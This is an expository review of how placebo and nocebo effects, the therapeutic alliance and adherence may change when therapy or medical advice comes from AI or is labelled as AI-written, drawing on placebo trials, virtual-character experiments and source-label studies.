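# Placebo, therapeutic alliance and adherence when care is delivered by AI

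## How trust can change what a treatment does

A treatment's result depends not only on its specific ingredient (the drug, operation or psychological technique) but also on what the patient expects, how well they get on with the provider and whether they follow the treatment. Researchers have studied these influences for decades as placebo effects, the therapeutic alliance and adherence, and in nearly all of that work they assumed the provider was human. Chatbots now offer therapy, language models (the software behind those chatbots) draft messages to patients, and doctors consult AI systems about their cases. These uses make it a practical question how much of the benefit remains when patients know that an AI is providing their care.

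Maria, an invented patient, has social anxiety disorder, a lasting fear of other people's scrutiny. Her clinic offers her internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy. Nine weekly online modules explain how anxiety works and set exercises in facing situations she normally avoids. Each week she submits her homework and a therapist writes back. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested a Swedish programme of this kind in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They put the therapist's time at roughly 20 minutes per patient per week, which limits how many people such programmes can reach and makes AI feedback attractive.

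Trust in a therapist may affect the outcome of treatment through expectation, relationship and behaviour. If Maria trusts her therapist, she may expect to improve, and that expectation may ease her anxiety. She may feel that the therapist understands her and shares her goals. She may also do the exercises, including the frightening ones. These routes closely match the "contextual model" of psychotherapy, an account of what all successful talking therapies have in common. Giotakos (2025) applied this model to therapy delivered by AI in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*.

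### Expectation: placebo and nocebo effects

A placebo is an inert treatment, such as a sugar pill or a sham procedure. The placebo effect is the improvement that comes from the patient's expectations, past learning and the treatment setting, rather than from the treatment's specific ingredient. Learning can produce this improvement without any deliberate belief. *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect* (Benedetti, 2025) gives the example of people who regularly take a painkiller and come to associate its shape, colour and taste with relief, until a sugar pill that looks the same also eases their pain. White coats and hospitals can become cues in the same way, and presumably a therapist's name at the end of a message can too.

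The placebo response is all the improvement in a group that takes a placebo. It includes the placebo effect, but also natural recovery and regression to the mean, in which people who join a trial when their symptoms are unusually bad tend to drift back towards their normal level. To isolate the placebo effect, researchers must subtract the improvement in another group that receives nothing. Benedetti points out that most clinical trials have no such group.

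*Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an asthma trial, presented there by the placebo researcher Ted Kaptchuk, in which 46 patients tried an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no intervention. They reported 50% relief with albuterol, 45% with the placebo inhaler and 21% with no intervention. The placebo response was therefore 45%, but the placebo effect, which excludes the relief patients reported with no intervention, was 24 percentage points.

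In a nocebo effect, by contrast, negative expectations make symptoms worse or produce side effects. Benedetti describes a review of migraine trials in which people on placebo reported the side effects of whichever drug the trial was testing. Loss of appetite and memory trouble, which are typical of anticonvulsants, appeared among placebo takers only in the anticonvulsant trials. Maria would experience something similar if she heard that a machine will write her feedback, expected the feedback to be cold or wrong, and felt worse because of that expectation.

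The 29 placebo researchers surveyed in *Implications of Placebo and Nocebo Effects for Clinical Practice* (Evers, Colloca and colleagues, 2018) agreed that expectations also change how well real drugs work and how well patients tolerate them. In "open-hidden" experiments, some patients know that they are receiving a treatment and others receive the same treatment without knowing it. *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps* (Gruszka, Burger and Jensen, 2019) recounts that the treatment works better when patients know. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study of social anxiety disorder, Maria's condition, in which researchers led some patients to believe that the antidepressant they were taking, escitalopram, was an "active placebo", a substance with side effects but no benefit for their condition. These patients responded at less than a third of the rate of patients who knew what they were taking.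 Both groups took the same drug but were told different things about it, and patients who read the same therapeutic message under a human or an AI byline are in nearly the same position.

### Relationship: the therapeutic alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and provider, together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. The definition goes back to the psychologist Edward Bordin, who proposed in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979) that the strength of this alliance matters more to the result than the school of therapy. In Maria's case, the goal might be to speak up in meetings, the task might be to do so once this week and write down what happened, and the bond is her confidence that the therapist has her interests at heart. Bordin had little direct evidence for the proposal, all of it from therapy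 in the psychoanalytic tradition. Researchers have since studied how strongly alliance and outcome are linked.

Bordin described the therapeutic alliance as one between a person who seeks change and a "change agent", and *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* (2025) reads that phrase as leaving room for smartphone apps. But Bordin also held that the alliance is strong when the demands of the therapy fit the personal characteristics of patient and therapist, and it is unclear what a program would contribute to that fit.

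Bordin also wrote that the bond that develops when a therapist hands over a form for recording daily behaviour differs in kind from the one that develops when a therapist shares personal feelings. Weekly comments on homework are closer to the first case. An AI that can sustain the bond Maria needs for her online modules might therefore fail in a therapy that asks patients to reveal their most protected thoughts, and a good result in one kind of treatment is weak evidence about the other.

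### Behaviour: adherence

Adherence is how far a patient does what was agreed, such as taking a drug or completing the modules of a therapy. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2003) distinguished it from the older idea of compliance, which means following instructions whether or not the patient agreed to them. WHO put average adherence to long-term treatment in developed countries at about 50%, and adherence to antidepressants at 40% to 70%. It also identified the quality of the relationship between patient and provider as an important influence on adherence, though how much trust itself contributes is a separate question.

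Trust may not matter equally at every stage of adherence. The taxonomy in *Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance* (2021) distinguishes taking the first dose, keeping to the schedule, and stopping. A patient could refuse to start a programme because an AI runs it, or start readily and stop in week four because she feels that nobody will notice. A trial that enrols only people willing to use AI would not capture such refusals.

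The routes also reinforce one another. A patient with a strong alliance tends to expect more from the therapy, and a patient who expects more has a better reason to do the exercises. Progress with the exercises then gives her a reason to trust the therapist.

### Which outcomes respond

Expectation most clearly affects what patients feel and report. In *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, Blease (2025) names pain, depression and anxiety; researchers surveyed by Evers and colleagues add fatigue, Parkinson's disease, allergies and immune deficiencies. Even for pain, the average effect is small, about five points on a 100-point scale in the Cochrane review that *Contextual effects* (2024) discusses.

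Placebos have less effect on measurements that don't depend on the patient's judgement. In the asthma trial, the drug increased the amount of air patients could force out of their lungs by 20.1%. The increase was 7.5% whether patients received the placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or no intervention, so the placebos had no effect on lung function, even though patients reported feeling much better after them. Researchers dispute whether this holds generally. The 2007 review *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* distinguishes between types of objective measure, and Gruszka and colleagues cite researchers who have found changes in immune responses.

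The outcomes that respond most are also the easiest to bias. Gruszka and colleagues note that patients who have had a warm encounter are more inclined to report improvement in order to please. Patients may not feel that obligation to a chatbot, so if they report less relief from an AI, part of the gap could be a smaller benefit and part could be less politeness. A questionnaire alone cannot separate the two.

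Trust can improve objective outcomes that expectation barely affects, because it can lead patients to adhere to treatment. Believing in a blood-pressure tablet may do little to the arteries, but taking it has a considerable effect, and WHO reported that only 51% of Americans in treatment for high blood pressure kept to their prescriptions.

### Three kinds of AI involvement

"Care by AI" takes different forms, and the risks differ between them. When an AI treats the patient directly, as a therapy chatbot does, the patient's expectations, therapeutic relationship and behaviour all depend on how the patient regards the AI.

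An AI can also write drafts that a clinician reviews. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, a language model drafted the feedback on patients' homework and a licensed psychologist checked every message before it went out. The psychologist changed none of them, so the model wrote every sentence, but the patient can still reasonably think that a professional takes responsibility for the message. Whether to call such a message human or AI is partly a matter of choice, and that choice may affect how the patient responds.

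Finally, a clinician can consult an AI and then speak to the patient in person. The patient's relationship is still with the clinician, but the patient may think less of a doctor for needing the AI, or more of one for checking. The editorial *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* (2026) summarises a survey in which most physicians had used generative AI, but mainly for administrative tasks. Evidence about chatbots is little help here, because the patient is trusting a doctor instead.

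### Stating the question exactly

When a clinic openly replaces a therapist with an AI, it changes both who writes the messages and who the patient is told writes them. Let Y(a, s) be the outcome when care comes from source *a* and the clinic names source *s*. Each source can be human or AI, giving four combinations. Here Y is the number of points by which symptoms fall, so higher is better, but it could be any outcome, such as an alliance score or the number of modules a patient completes. Y is an average over many patients because nobody can go through the same therapy afresh under all four combinations.

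The effect of the content is the change that follows when AI replaces the human as actual source while the stated source stays human:

Content effect = Y(AI, human) − Y(human, human)

The label effect is the change that follows when only the stated source switches to AI. For content that an AI wrote:

Label effect = Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)

In the sum of these two lines Y(AI, human) cancels, which leaves the effect of open replacement:

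Y(AI, AI) − Y(human, human)

Researchers can equally measure the label effect on content that a human wrote, as Y(human, AI) − Y(human, human). The two label effects need not agree. The gap between them is the interaction:

Interaction = [Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human)] − [Y(human, AI) − Y(human, human)]

When the interaction is zero, the label has the same effect whoever wrote the content. Otherwise, the effect of open replacement is the sum of the content effect, the label effect on human-written content, and the interaction.

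The following numbers are invented. In both cases AI content is as good as human content when patients believe that a human wrote it.

| Actual source | Stated source | Symptom reduction, no interaction (invented) | Symptom reduction, with interaction (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 10 | 10 |
| AI | Human | 10 | 10 |
| Human | AI | 8 | 6 |
| AI | AI | 8 | 8 |

If the content and label effects don't interact, the content effect is 10 − 10 = 0 and the label effect is 8 − 10 = −2. A trial that presented all the feedback as human would find no difference, and a newspaper could truthfully report that AI matched the therapists. But if a clinic then openly replaced human feedback with AI feedback, its patients would do two points worse.

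If the effect of an AI label depends on who wrote the messages, openly replacing a therapist with AI could lose two points while putting an AI label on a therapist's messages loses four. Perhaps patients who expect a machine find a therapist's personal asides jarring. The loss measured by labeling human-written messages as AI would then be twice the true loss from open replacement.

The crossed trial by Hlynsson and colleagues tested all four combinations of actual and stated source, human or AI, with real patients. To do so, the researchers had to mislead half of the people who received feedback, who had consented in advance to the possibility. Ordinary care cannot honestly produce the two combinations in which the label is false. At the end of the trial, the researchers also recorded whether participants thought a human or an AI had written to them, which can differ from what they were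 told. If many patients doubt the label, its measured effect will be smaller than it would be if everyone accepted it.

The notation simplifies by leaving out a category for drafts that a clinician reviews, which are partly human and partly AI. A study that treated them as a third source would need nine cells instead of four.

### What it would mean for the benefit to survive

In the strictest sense, the benefit survives if open replacement does not reduce it. Researchers usually test this with a non-inferiority trial, in which they choose a margin beforehand and then check whether the new treatment is worse by more than that. Hlynsson and colleagues set their margin at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on a 68-point scale of social anxiety. If the invented loss of two points were on that scale, the AI would count as non-inferior in a large enough trial, even though its patients did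 worse.

A smaller benefit can still be worth having. Suppose the example also includes a waiting list whose members improve by three points without treatment. Human feedback then gives patients seven points more than waiting, and open AI feedback gives them five, which is still a substantial gain for someone who would otherwise wait. If the exercises alone account for four of those points, trust contributes three points with the human therapist and one with the AI. Patients who get the AI feedback therefore keep five sevenths of the treatment's benefit but only a third of the part that came from trust. This arithmetic assumes that the two parts add up, which may be wrong, since expectation can also change how well the specific ingredient works.

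Some patients may instead benefit from the absence of a human. Giotakos observes that anonymity draws in people whom the stigma of mental illness has isolated, and Blease points to patients who find it easier to discuss sensitive matters when no human is judging them. Maria, whose illness is a fear of scrutiny, might tell an AI what she would hide from a therapist. The label effect could be positive for patients like her, but an average would conceal this. If a quarter of patients gained four points from knowing that the source was an AI and the rest lost four, the average would again be a loss of two. A clinic that let patients choose might then do better than a human-only or AI-only service, provided that patients can tell in advance which group they belong to.

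## Placebo experiments with human, virtual and AI-labelled providers

Placebo researchers have long varied who gives a treatment, what that person says and how warmly they say it, while keeping the treatment the same. Nearly all of them used human providers, so their results show what a machine would have to match. In a few newer experiments, a computer or animated character replaces the human provider, or the provider is labelled as AI. These experiments come closer to what happens when patients know that no human is treating them.

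### Knowing that a treatment has begun

In open-hidden experiments, a clinician gives the open dose in full view, and a computer-controlled pump delivers the hidden dose through a drip already in the patient's arm. In the early 1980s, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and their colleagues found that salt water given openly to patients who had just had dental surgery relieved pain about as well as a hidden dose of 6 to 8 milligrams of morphine. Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues (2003), in *Open versus hidden medical treatments*, found that the sedative diazepam reduced anxiety after surgery when a doctor gave it openly but had no effect when the pump gave it in secret.

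Blease draws a parallel with AI care. If the source and visibility of a treatment affect its result, the patient's belief about whether a human or a chatbot is answering may affect it too. The parallel is loose because the pump removed both the clinician and the patient's knowledge of the treatment, while a patient who openly receives therapy from an AI knows she is in treatment and lacks only a human clinician. The drop in effect from open to hidden administration is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI label would reduce a treatment's effect.

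The escitalopram experiment from the previous section comes closer, because every patient knew that they were taking a capsule. In *Do You Believe It?* (Faria et al., 2017), 46 patients with social anxiety disorder took the same daily dose for nine weeks. Half of the correctly informed patients responded, against 14% of those who expected side effects and no benefit, which is a very large gap for a change of description. But the false description denied that the treatment could work at all. A clinic that offered Maria AI feedback would still be recommending it, so an AI label would probably lower response rates by less.

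### Warmth, competence and the provider's own beliefs

In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) tried to separate the effect of a provider's procedure from the effect of the provider's manner. They assigned 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a disorder of abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits, to three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list. Another received sham acupuncture, with needles that retract instead of piercing the skin, from a practitioner who spent under five minutes on the first visit and hardly spoke. The third group received the same sham acupuncture after a 45-minute conversation in which the practitioner asked about their symptoms and their lives, listened, sympathised and expressed confidence in the treatment.

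After three weeks, 28% of the waiting-list patients reported adequate relief, as did 44% of those who had the brisk visit and 62% of those who had the warm one. The ritual with the needles added 16 percentage points and the conversation another 18. A language model could write most of what the warm practitioner said, but the trial did not test whether patients would benefit as much from the same words if they knew a model had written them.

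A provider's warmth may also need to be combined with competence to influence placebo responses. In *Harnessing the placebo effect*, Howe, Goyer and Crum (2017) pricked the skin of 164 participants with histamine, which raises an itchy bump on almost anyone. The provider then applied a cream with no active ingredient and predicted that it would either calm the reaction or make it worse. The prediction affected the size of the bump most when the provider was both warm and competent, and had no effect when the provider was cold and inept. Participants' politeness towards the provider cannot explain this result, because the outcome was a physical reaction. The study compared an encouraging prediction with a discouraging one, so a warm and competent provider may also have made the discouraging prediction more harmful.

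Providers can influence patients even when their words are fixed. In three experiments with 194 participants, researchers cast some people as doctors and others as patients. The doctors learned about a painkilling cream, "thermedol", and an inert control cream, and tried both on their own arms. Both creams were the same petroleum jelly, and thermedol seemed to work only because the researchers secretly paired it with heat of 43°C instead of 47°C. The doctors then applied both creams to their patients, under instructions not to reveal any difference, and every patient received 47°C.

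In the first experiment, patients reported 7.3 points less pain with thermedol on a 100-point scale. They also sweated less, a sign of lower arousal, and their faces showed less pain. Patients rated doctors as more empathetic when the doctors applied the cream they believed in. The doctors' facial expressions differed between the two creams, but a statistical test did not show that these expressions carried the effect to patients.

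The order of the creams may explain part of the pain result. In the first experiment the control cream always came first, so patients might simply have been getting used to the heat. When the researchers reversed the order for some pairs in the second experiment, the benefit of thermedol disappeared. Patients reported 2.3 points more pain with it, a difference that could be chance, compared with 7.4 points less in the original order. If the effects of the doctor's belief and the order of the creams simply add up, belief reduced reported pain by about 2.6 points and coming second reduced it by about 4.8. The influence of a provider's belief seems real but smaller than the headline result.

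An AI that delivers care by text has no face or tone of voice that could reveal private doubts. Patients might therefore do better with it than with a half-hearted therapist, but those who would otherwise see an enthusiastic one might lose a benefit that isn't in the treatment manual.

### Placebos without deception

Open-label placebos, which patients take knowing they are inert, are evidence that placebo effects don't require deception. A treatment openly delivered by AI might therefore still produce them.

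In *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, Ashar, Sun and colleagues (2024) report a trial of 101 adults whose back pain had lasted almost ten years on average. They assigned 51 people to a single injection of salt water into the back in addition to their usual care, and 50 to usual care alone.

The injection came at the end of an elaborate visit. Patients went to a private orthopaedic centre, watched two videos and talked with the treating physician, whose manner the trial protocol required to be empathic and validating. The videos and the conversation made five points:

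- The injection was a placebo with no active ingredient.
- Placebos can have powerful effects.
- They prompt the body to release its own opioids.
- They can work automatically, even when the patient knows that they are inert.
- A positive attitude may help but is not necessary.

Patients then changed into a medical gown, and the physician injected the salt water where their back hurt most.

One month later, pain in the placebo group was 0.61 points lower than in the usual-care group on a scale from 0 to 10, about 0.45 standard deviations. Ashar and colleagues note that common treatments such as anti-inflammatory drugs have effects of similar size, but the difference is modest. Of the 44 placebo patients who came back at one month, 20 had at least 30% less pain, compared with 18 of the 47 in usual care. The main outcome was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the 95% confidence interval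 for the standardised difference narrowly included zero. At one year the difference in pain was no longer significant, while depression, anger, anxiety and sleep were better in the placebo group. No patient reported harm.

Brain scans showed that, while a balloon under the back caused pain, patients in the placebo group had more activity in two frontal regions that help regulate pain and less in the thalamus and motor cortex. At rest, one of these frontal regions had become more closely coupled with a part of the brainstem that dampens pain signals. Ashar and colleagues note that deceptive placebos produce a broadly similar pattern in healthy volunteers.

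So the placebo benefit does not require deception. The trial cannot show whether it requires a human provider, because the placebo group received the physician's attention, the videos, the gown and the needle together, and the comparison group received none of them. Ashar and colleagues attribute the benefit to the psychosocial context rather than the injection.

In an earlier trial, *Placebos without deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010), 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome all had the same quality of interaction with providers, and half also received openly inert pills. Adequate relief was more common with the pills (59% against 35%), so they added something beyond a warm encounter. Because every patient had that encounter, the trial does not show whether the pills would have worked without it.

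The explanation given with an open placebo appears to matter. In *Is the rationale more important than deception?*, Locher and colleagues (2017) applied heat to 160 healthy volunteers. On pain ratings, an open placebo with an explanation did about as well as a deceptive one, and an open placebo without an explanation did worse. A chatbot can give such an explanation at length and at any hour, so open-label placebo is a natural way to test whether the explanation has to come from a person.

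### When a computer gives the suggestion

Researchers had the idea of replacing the human in placebo experiments before today's chatbots existed, because an experimenter who knows which patients are getting the placebo may treat them differently without noticing. In *A virtual experimenter to increase standardization for the investigation of placebo effects*, Horing, Newsome and colleagues (2016) proposed using "Dr. Halsey", an animated on-screen character who would say exactly the same thing to everyone. They planned three ways of delivering the instructions: the character, a human experimenter, and a written text with a recorded voice. That design would have come close to answering this section's question.

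The next experiment dropped the human experimenter for logistical reasons. In *A virtual experimenter does not increase placebo hypoalgesia*, Horing, Beadle and colleagues (2020) asked 54 healthy students to hold a hand in water at 47°C for one minute, five times, and to rate the pain continuously from 0 to 100. The students then went into a neighbouring room, where they received instructions either from a life-size Dr. Halsey, whose gaze followed their heads, or from text on the same screen with the same recorded voice. Some were told that they would get no treatment. Others got a lactose pill from a machine and were told it was an effective painkiller. After 30 minutes everyone put their hand back in the water.

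The placebo worked with the text, where pain fell by 8.0 points in students who took the pill and by 0.6 in students who had no treatment. With Dr. Halsey, pain fell by 4.2 points with the pill and by 6.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted a stronger placebo effect from the more human-like source. Students felt more strongly that someone was present when Dr. Halsey spoke, but they did not pay more attention, understand the message better or expect more relief.

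The success of the text condition matters more here than the failure of the character, because it means that a suggestion from a screen, with a recorded voice and a pill dispenser, can produce a measurable placebo effect with no human in the room. But a human experimenter had greeted the students, explained the session and run the pain test in a university laboratory, and this must have given the pill some of its credibility.

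The sample was also small, with 9 to 17 students in each of the four groups. When the students rated each session afterwards with a single number, both the text and the character produced a placebo effect, and the difference between them disappeared. Horing and colleagues doubted that an animated character eliminates placebo responses.

Neither condition varied what the students believed about who was speaking. A related experiment is more useful for that question, although it tested encouragement rather than a placebo. In *Social support of virtual characters reduces pain perception* (2024), Neumann, Andreatta and colleagues applied painful heat to the forearms of 97 healthy adults wearing virtual reality headsets. In some rounds, either a lifelike human character who nodded and smiled or a static wooden figure with a human voice praised and reassured them ("You're doing a great job!").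 In other rounds, participants heard neutral words such as "desk", or nothing.

A computer controlled every character. The researchers told about half of the participants this and told the rest that another participant was controlling their character. To support the false story, they showed a video of the supposed set-up, sent in an accomplice who pretended to be the other participant, and staged a connection failure during which her distorted voice asked for help. In the notation of the previous section, the actual source was the same for everyone and only the stated source changed.

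Encouragement made the heat less unpleasant. On a 100-point scale, participants rated its unpleasantness 56 with the lifelike character, 60 with the wooden figure and 65 with neutral words. The difference between the two characters was significant for unpleasantness but not for pain intensity. Heart rate did not change with encouragement, and sweating did not fall. What the researchers said about who was in control did not significantly affect any of the pain ratings.

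The manipulation was too weak to show that the label does not matter. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they had felt that a human was controlling the lifelike character. Those told that it was a human gave an average rating of 61, and those told the truth gave 48. The difference was not statistically significant, so the two groups may have held much the same belief. Neumann and colleagues had also planned their sample to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups, so they could have missed a smaller label effect.

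### Learning relief from an avatar

People can develop a placebo effect by watching someone else get better. White, Watson and colleagues, in *Context-Dependent Placebo Hypoalgesia Through Observational Learning*, used this to compare a human with a digital double. Their 47 participants watched a man receive painful heat with two inert creams, one blue and one green, and appear to feel relief with only one. Participants saw either the man himself or an avatar animated from his recorded face and movements, and they saw each version both through a virtual reality headset and on a tablet. They then received the same heat and creams themselves.

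The average pain ratings, from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Setting | Who demonstrated | Pain with control cream | Pain with placebo cream | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | Human | 18.46 | 17.41 | 1.05 |
| Headset | Avatar | 16.63 | 12.90 | 3.73 |
| Tablet | Human | 19.85 | 14.33 | 5.52 |
| Tablet | Avatar | 18.32 | 16.11 | 2.21 |

The avatar produced more relief in the headset, and the human produced more on the tablet. The university's news service presented this pattern as a reason to match the character to the medium in Maryland Today's *UMD-led Study Supports Role for VR in Pain Relief*. Averaged over the two settings, the human produced 3.3 points of relief and the avatar 3.0, so the avatar was almost as effective.

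These effects are small, and incidental features of the experiment had larger ones. A green placebo cream gave 6.6 points more relief than a blue one, and participants who received the placebo before the control reported 8.3 points more relief than those who received the control first. With incidental effects that large, the crossover between headset and tablet needs to be replicated before anyone designs a treatment around it.

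Participants judged the man to be in much more pain than his avatar when neither had the placebo (72 against 50 in the headset, 72 against 55 on the tablet). This difference did not explain how much relief participants later felt themselves, so they could sympathise less with an artificial figure and still learn from it.

Even if an avatar in a headset works as well as a man on a tablet, it may be much less effective than a man in the same room. In the meta-analysis *Learning pain from others*, the average effect was 0.94 standard deviations for watching someone in person and 0.21 for watching photographs or videos. The difference between the two formats was statistically significant, but the estimate for live demonstrations was very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 2.08).

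The avatar in this experiment was also a fellow sufferer, not a provider. It gave no advice and claimed no expertise, so patients had no reason to question its competence.

### Impressive machines and AI labels

AI could also affect expectation through its reputation. Companies promise that AI will tailor treatment to the individual, and patients might respond to that promise. Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* with 102 healthy adults (17 in a pilot study and 85 in the main experiment).

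All participants gave saliva for a sham genetic test and wore electrodes on their fingers for a sham skin test. They then saw a defunct electrical stimulator with flashing lights, a buzz and more than a dozen dials and switches, which supposedly relieved pain. For one group, the experimenter adjusted the dials to match the "results" of the tests. The control group heard that the tests only checked whether they were eligible, and that the machine worked for people in general. To make the machine seem to work, the researchers secretly lowered the heat on participants' arms whenever the machine was on. Then they kept the heat constant and measured how much less pain participants reported with the machine running.

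In the main experiment, people who thought the machine was personalised reported 5.8 points less pain (11%), while the control group reported 1.4 points less (3%). The assistant who ran the pain test did not know who was in which group, which reduces the risk that the assistant's expectations influenced the result. The standardised effect was small, and the outcome was again a rating by healthy young people. The researchers warned everyone that about one person in ten had brief side effects such as itching or dizziness. They expected the personalised group to report fewer side effects, but both groups reported similarly few.

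Sandra and colleagues mention AI as one of the technologies that may soon widen the use of personalised treatment. In their experiment, a human experimenter in a medical building read out the results and turned the dials in front of participants. The experiment supports the view that, when a person gives the treatment, presenting a device as personalised makes it a stronger placebo. It leaves open whether participants would be persuaded if a program told them its treatment was personalised.

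Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of the AI label itself in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, a study prompted by companies that exaggerate the AI in their products. They asked 28 students to click on targets of different sizes and distances, a standard test of pointing devices. Each student used the same ordinary mouse three times. The researchers described it once as a normal mouse, once as a mouse with predictive AI that smoothed jerky movements, and once as a mouse that adapted to heart rate and sweat through a biosensor. The AI and the biosensor were both fake. When asked at the end, no student reported having suspected deception.

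Before starting, students expected to do better with AI. Their average expectation on a seven-point scale was 3.6 for the normal mouse and 5.6 for both predictive AI and the biosensor. Their performance was nearly the same with all three, at 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second respectively on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. Students also reported no significant difference in workload or ease of use, although in interviews many described the AI mouse as smoother or faster.

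Other experiments with sham AI have had mixed results. In the studies that von Felten and colleagues review, one group of participants thought they performed better with supposed AI support even though their performance had not changed, and another group reacted faster. Players felt more immersed in a game when they heard that it used AI. These effects seem to depend heavily on the task, and pain and anxiety respond to expectation more readily than well-practised hand movements such as clicking on targets do. The mouse experiment is best read as a warning about measurement, because a patient's high expectations of an AI do not show that she has benefited from it.

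### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published experiment in which a present-day conversational AI delivers a placebo suggestion for a bodily symptom. Existing research on chatbots and pain concerns treatment. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* (Zamora-Tortosa, Heredia-Ciuró and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of such programs and found improvements, most consistently in pain intensity. Those programs help patients monitor their symptoms and manage their own pain, so the benefit combines the effects of specific techniques with those of patients' expectations. *A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain* (Slepian, Buryk-Iggers and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot built on generative AI, but assessed whether patients found it acceptable and usable.

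The missing experiment would not be hard to design, and it would not require deceiving patients. Researchers could give patients the same pills, openly labelled as inert, and vary whether a clinician, a chatbot identified as one, or nobody explains them. A chat could easily cover the five points from the back pain trial. Adding a comparison group for each kind of explanation, with the same conversation but no pills, would show whether the pills add anything when a chatbot explains them.

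The experiment would have to be large. If a placebo from a human clinician has an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, as in the back pain trial, and one from an AI has half that effect, the difference between the two effects is about 0.22 standard deviations. With four groups (human or AI, with or without pills), researchers would need roughly 620 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Repeated measurements on the same person could reduce that number considerably. Still, experiments with 47 or 54 participants could have detected only an enormous loss, so they provide little evidence against a moderate one.

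### Could generative AI strengthen both effects?

Blease argues that text-generating AI may amplify both placebo and nocebo effects. Written words already shape expectations, Blease notes, and patients who read their clinical notes online often find more meaning in them than clinicians intend. People also tend to treat chatbots as if they were human, often unintentionally, and credit them with empathy and competence. AI produces fluent, confident text quickly, and notes written with AI tend to be longer and to explain medical terms better than a hurried doctor's. All of this could raise patients' hopes and so strengthen placebo effects.

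The same qualities could do harm. A chatbot can state falsehoods confidently, and a patient who notices or fears an error may become anxious. Some patients find its eagerness to please insincere. Blease also cites a 2023 survey in which almost two-thirds of American adults did not trust health systems to use AI responsibly. Blease presents the argument as exploratory and says that direct evidence is lacking.

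The experiments support the idea that words can affect a symptom without a person in the room. A placebo suggestion on a screen reduced pain in the 2020 hot-water experiment, and encouragement from a computer-controlled character reduced it in the virtual reality experiment.

Evidence that human-like qualities add to the effect is mixed. A lifelike character reduced the unpleasantness of heat more than a wooden figure did, but by less than four points out of 100, and Dr. Halsey did no better than plain text. All of these characters followed scripts, which seriously limits the comparison. The practitioner in the irritable bowel trial responded to what each patient said, as current chatbots can. If that responsiveness made the 45-minute conversation work, experiments with scripted characters have underestimated what AI can do.

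The evidence is weakest for the link between expectation and outcome, on which Blease's argument depends in both directions. The AI label on the mouse raised expectations by two points out of seven but changed nothing else. In the hot-water experiment, the pill-takers who had heard from Dr. Halsey expected about as much relief as those who had read the text. Within Dr. Halsey's group, the students who expected the most relief got the least, possibly because they were more disappointed. In the back pain trial, patients' expectations before treatment did not predict who would benefit. So a survey of how much patients expect from AI is weak evidence of how they will fare.

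There is almost no evidence on nocebo effects in AI-delivered care. In one experiment that von Felten and colleagues cite, describing a sham AI in negative terms did not lower people's expectations of it. That experiment tested performance and involved no illness and no error for participants to discover. The strongest evidence that discouraging information causes harm still comes from human care, for example from patients who thought their escitalopram would not reduce their anxiety. Nobody has shown that being told "an AI wrote this" has a comparable effect on a symptom.

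Clinicians must warn patients about side effects, but the warning can itself cause them. Blease sees an opportunity for chatbots here, because "80% of people do not experience side effects" is as true as "20% do" and less frightening, and fatigue would not stop a chatbot from using the gentler wording. Blease adds that patients from marginalised groups often receive colder and more negative communication, and that a program that cannot see a patient's skin colour or weight might treat them more evenly. The experiments in this section did not test this possibility. Most of their participants were university students, and in the back pain trial 87% were white and everyone had at least some college education.

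## Experiments that change only the stated source of advice or support

Placebo experiments offer almost no evidence about the effect of telling people that an AI wrote a message. Psychologists have tested this directly, but they have mostly measured people's opinions of the message, not their symptoms. In the usual design, everyone reads the same text, but participants are randomly told that either a doctor or an AI wrote it. They then rate how empathic and reliable the text is, and how willing they would be to follow it.

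Everyone reads the same text, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the label. In the notation of the first section, this label effect is Y(AI, AI) − Y(AI, human) for a text written by an AI, where Y is the rating. The design cannot show whether AI writes better or worse messages than people do, because there is only one text to rate.

### Medical advice under a doctor's name or an AI's

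Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short exchanges from an online health service, each consisting of a patient's question and an answer. The questions were about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia (a fear of situations that are hard to escape) and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them. The researchers told a third of the participants that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third, accurately, that a doctor and an AI had produced them together.

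The first of their two experiments had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Participants rated the answers as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) under the AI label than under the doctor's. The joint label lowered the ratings about as much (d = 0.26 and 0.29), so naming a doctor alongside the AI did not help. These effects are small. A randomly chosen participant who saw the doctor's label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Participants found the answers equally easy to understand under all three labels, so they were not marking down everything connected with AI.

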